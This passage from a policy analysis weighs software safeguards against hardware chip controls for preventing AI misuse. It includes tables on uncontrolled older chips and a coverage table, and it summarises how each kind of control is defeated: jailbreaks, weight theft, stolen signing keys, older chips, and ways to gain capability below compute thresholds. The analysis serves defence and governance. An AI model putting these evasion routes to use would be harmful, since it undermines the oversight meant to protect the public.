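| Time since every new chip began to carry the control | Sales still double every 9 months | Sales double every 18 months | Sales stop growing |
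|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 years | 6% | 14% | 27% |
| 4 years | 2.5% | 9% | 21% |

A collapse in AI investment would keep older chips important for much longer. They might also become cheap as failed companies sold their equipment.

The stock of chips without the control also grows while the control is being developed. At the present rate, it would grow fourfold in 18 months, the shortest development period, and about 40-fold in four years, the longest. The second figure is hard to believe, given the electricity and money it would require, but each year of delay still adds far more uncontrolled chips than the year before.

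### Why 6% can be enough

The older chips still exist, and their share of the world's computing power falls only because the total grows. Having only 6% of that power makes it hard to train a frontier model, but running a stolen or altered one takes perhaps 40 chips, and the 6% includes many times that number.

The Firefox test gives a sense of scale. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour per data-centre chip, $1,000 pays for 40 chips for 10 hours. A control that missed one chip in a thousand would still leave far more than 40 chips uncontrolled.

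Most older chips would belong to companies with little reason to help criminals. Five American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they held the same share of the older chips, the older chips owned by others would make up less than 2% of all computing power after three years. The cloud companies could control who rents their older chips through identity checks, which are a software-level control. But even 2% would be a large amount of computing power, and chips without a hardware control would become more attractive to smugglers once new chips had one.

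More efficient models make the problem worse. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall comes from better chips and price competition, which don't help someone using old hardware. A more cautious assumption is that better models and software cut the number of old chips needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year.

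| Years after new chips gain the control | Older chips' share of computing power | Chips needed for one copy | Copies that 1 million older chips can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 40% | 13 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 16% | 4.4 | 225,000 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.5 | 675,000 |

In the second column, the control looks more complete each year, but the last column shows that the older chips could do 27 times as much of the original kind of harm. By then, a single eight-chip machine could run five copies.

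The comparison holds the capability fixed, which is partly reassuring because defenders would have three years to prepare for a skill they already knew about, and would have much better models themselves. It is less reassuring for biology, where a software update cannot protect people or hospitals.

Efficiency also weakens rules based on the size of a training run. AISI points out that the cost of developing a given capability has historically fallen fast, so more and more groups become able to build it. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, well below the European threshold of 10^25. Ansari lists four ways, identified by other researchers, in which developers could already gain capability without crossing such a line:

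- training an existing model a little further
- transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one
- enlarging a model after its initial training
- spending more computation when the model answers instead of when it learns

A regulator could lower the threshold as efficiency improved, but a lower threshold would cover many more harmless projects. If chips enforced the threshold in hardware, lowering it might also require an update that the chips' owners had reasons to avoid.

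### Cost and who pays

Hardware-level and software-level controls no longer differ much in running costs. For the cluster of 10,000 chips described earlier, the chips alone cost $75 million a year. Anthropic's first classifiers would have used nearly $18 million worth of that computing power, and the latest version would use about $750,000 worth, or 1%. Well-configured confidential computing has a similar overhead, slowing inference by between less than 1% and about 3%.

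Hardware controls cost more up front than software controls. The circuits are cheap, since embedded off-switches would take up about 0.5% of a chip and throttles much less. Most of the expense is in design, testing and enclosures, and flexHEG's designers estimated $10 million to $100 million for research alone. Location checks are the cheapest to add, and CSET found them better value than physical inspections. The main drawback of an air gap is lost time. For restoration, most of the cost is the victim's spending on backups and practice.

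Different people also pay for software-level and hardware-level controls. A provider pays for its own classifiers and investigators and passes the cost on to its customers. A company can save money by neglecting these safeguards, and AISI's uneven results suggest that some do. If a control is built into every chip, all buyers pay for it, including a university that studies the weather. This is unfair to harmless users, but it also means that a careless AI company cannot opt out. Taxpayers would pay for inspectors and licensing authorities, and chipmakers might lose foreign sales.

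### What each control covers

The table rates every control against the five routes to misuse. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. Controls that nobody has built are rated as if they worked as designed.

| Control | 1. Customer of a hosted model | 2. Stolen weights | 3. Altered open-weight model | 4. Barred group with chips | 5. Insider | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
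| Training to refuse | Partial | Slight | Slight | None | Slight | Yes |
| Classifiers | Partial, best for biology | None | None | None | Partial | Yes |
| Identity checks, restricted access | Partial | Slight | Slight | Partial, for rented chips | Slight | Yes |
| Monitoring and bans | Partial | Slight | None | Slight | Partial | Yes |
| Location checks | None | None | None | Partial | None | In part |
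| Attestation with encrypted weights | Slight | Partial | None | None | Slight | In part |
| Sealed chips | Slight | Strong | None | Partial | Slight | No |
| Operating licences | None | Slight | Slight | Strong, once officials identify the chips | None | No |
| Networking limits | None | None | None | Partial, for large training runs | None | No |
| Throttles | Slight | None | None | Slight | Slight | No |
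| Air gap | None | Strong | None | None | Slight | In part |
| Restoration | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Limits damage | Yes |

Software controls provide most of the protection against misuse by customers, while hardware controls are the main protection against theft and smuggling. Insiders are difficult to stop with either, because they have authorised access and may be able to use versions of a model with fewer safeguards. Restoration is the only measure rated better than "slight" against altered open-weight models, and it helps the victim after the attack.

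Software-level and hardware-level controls fail in different ways. An attacker can get around software-level controls by jailbreaking the model, switching to a less careful company or obtaining the weights. Hardware-level controls fail when an attacker opens the chip, steals a signing key, uses an older chip or needs too little computing power to be affected. Someone skilled at jailbreaking or a smuggler with thousands of servers may be able to defeat only one kind of control, while a state could defeat both.

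### Harm to legitimate users

Software-level controls make frequent but usually minor mistakes. A student whose chemistry question triggers a classifier can rephrase it or ask elsewhere. A wrongly closed account is worse, especially for a business that depends on it, though the provider can reopen it the same day.

Hardware controls would produce fewer errors than software controls, but the errors would have larger consequences. A failure at a licensing authority could stop a million chips, and a false alarm in a sealed enclosure might destroy the chip inside. Many of the people affected would never have used AI for anything risky.

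Hardware-level and software-level controls both threaten privacy. Software-level monitoring requires a company to examine conversations that may concern someone's health or business plans. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could also let its operators spy unreasonably on people using chips for legitimate purposes. A well-designed hardware meter intrudes less, because a count of chip-hours reveals much less than a conversation. But users can leave a chatbot company more easily than they can avoid a rule built into every chip on the market.

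### Which to build first

Supporters of hardware controls can point out that AISI has broken every software safeguard it has tested, and that none of them works once the weights are stolen. Chips also have the longest lead time, so if governments wait until software has clearly failed, the chips they need will be years away and the stock of uncontrolled chips will be many times larger. That is a good argument for starting the research now, but a weaker one for relying on the finished chips, which would do little about the campaigns that OpenAI exposed or the attacks that GLM 5.3 produced. Those are the kinds of misuse for which there is already evidence.

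The argument for starting with software controls is that they already exist and are improving quickly. The best classifiers add about 1% to computing costs, and a company could adopt them this year. Extending the safeguards used for biology to other subjects, and bringing the weakest companies up to the standard of the strongest, would probably prevent more misuse before 2030 than any new chip. Neither step requires a scientific breakthrough, but both require companies to spend money on safeguards that most customers never notice, so a legal minimum may be necessary. Even then, open-weight models would match the capabilities of the safeguarded models within months.

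Ma and Forzani argue for layers, since each kind of safeguard rests on an assumption that can fail. Refusal training assumes the model will comply, controls on access assume that people oversee what the model does, and export controls assume that the danger comes from unauthorised users. If two layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes both is

P = chance of passing the first × chance of passing the second

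so a classifier that misses 5% of attacks and a second barrier that misses 20% would together miss 1%. There is some evidence for this within software. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier made more independent mistakes than two classifiers did, and that together they stopped more attacks than either did alone.

The chances of getting past software-level and hardware-level controls can be multiplied only where both apply. Someone running an altered open-weight model on old chips faces neither a classifier nor a licence, so their chance of getting through remains 100%. Most software-level and hardware-level controls guard different routes to misuse, so having both usually protects more routes rather than adding a second barrier to the same one.

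Hardware and software controls reinforce each other on models that developers have kept closed. In controlled deployment, described earlier, the software controls which requests the model refuses, and the hardware makes the software harder to switch off. A company can already set up a basic version with confidential computing, provided it trusts the data centre's owner.
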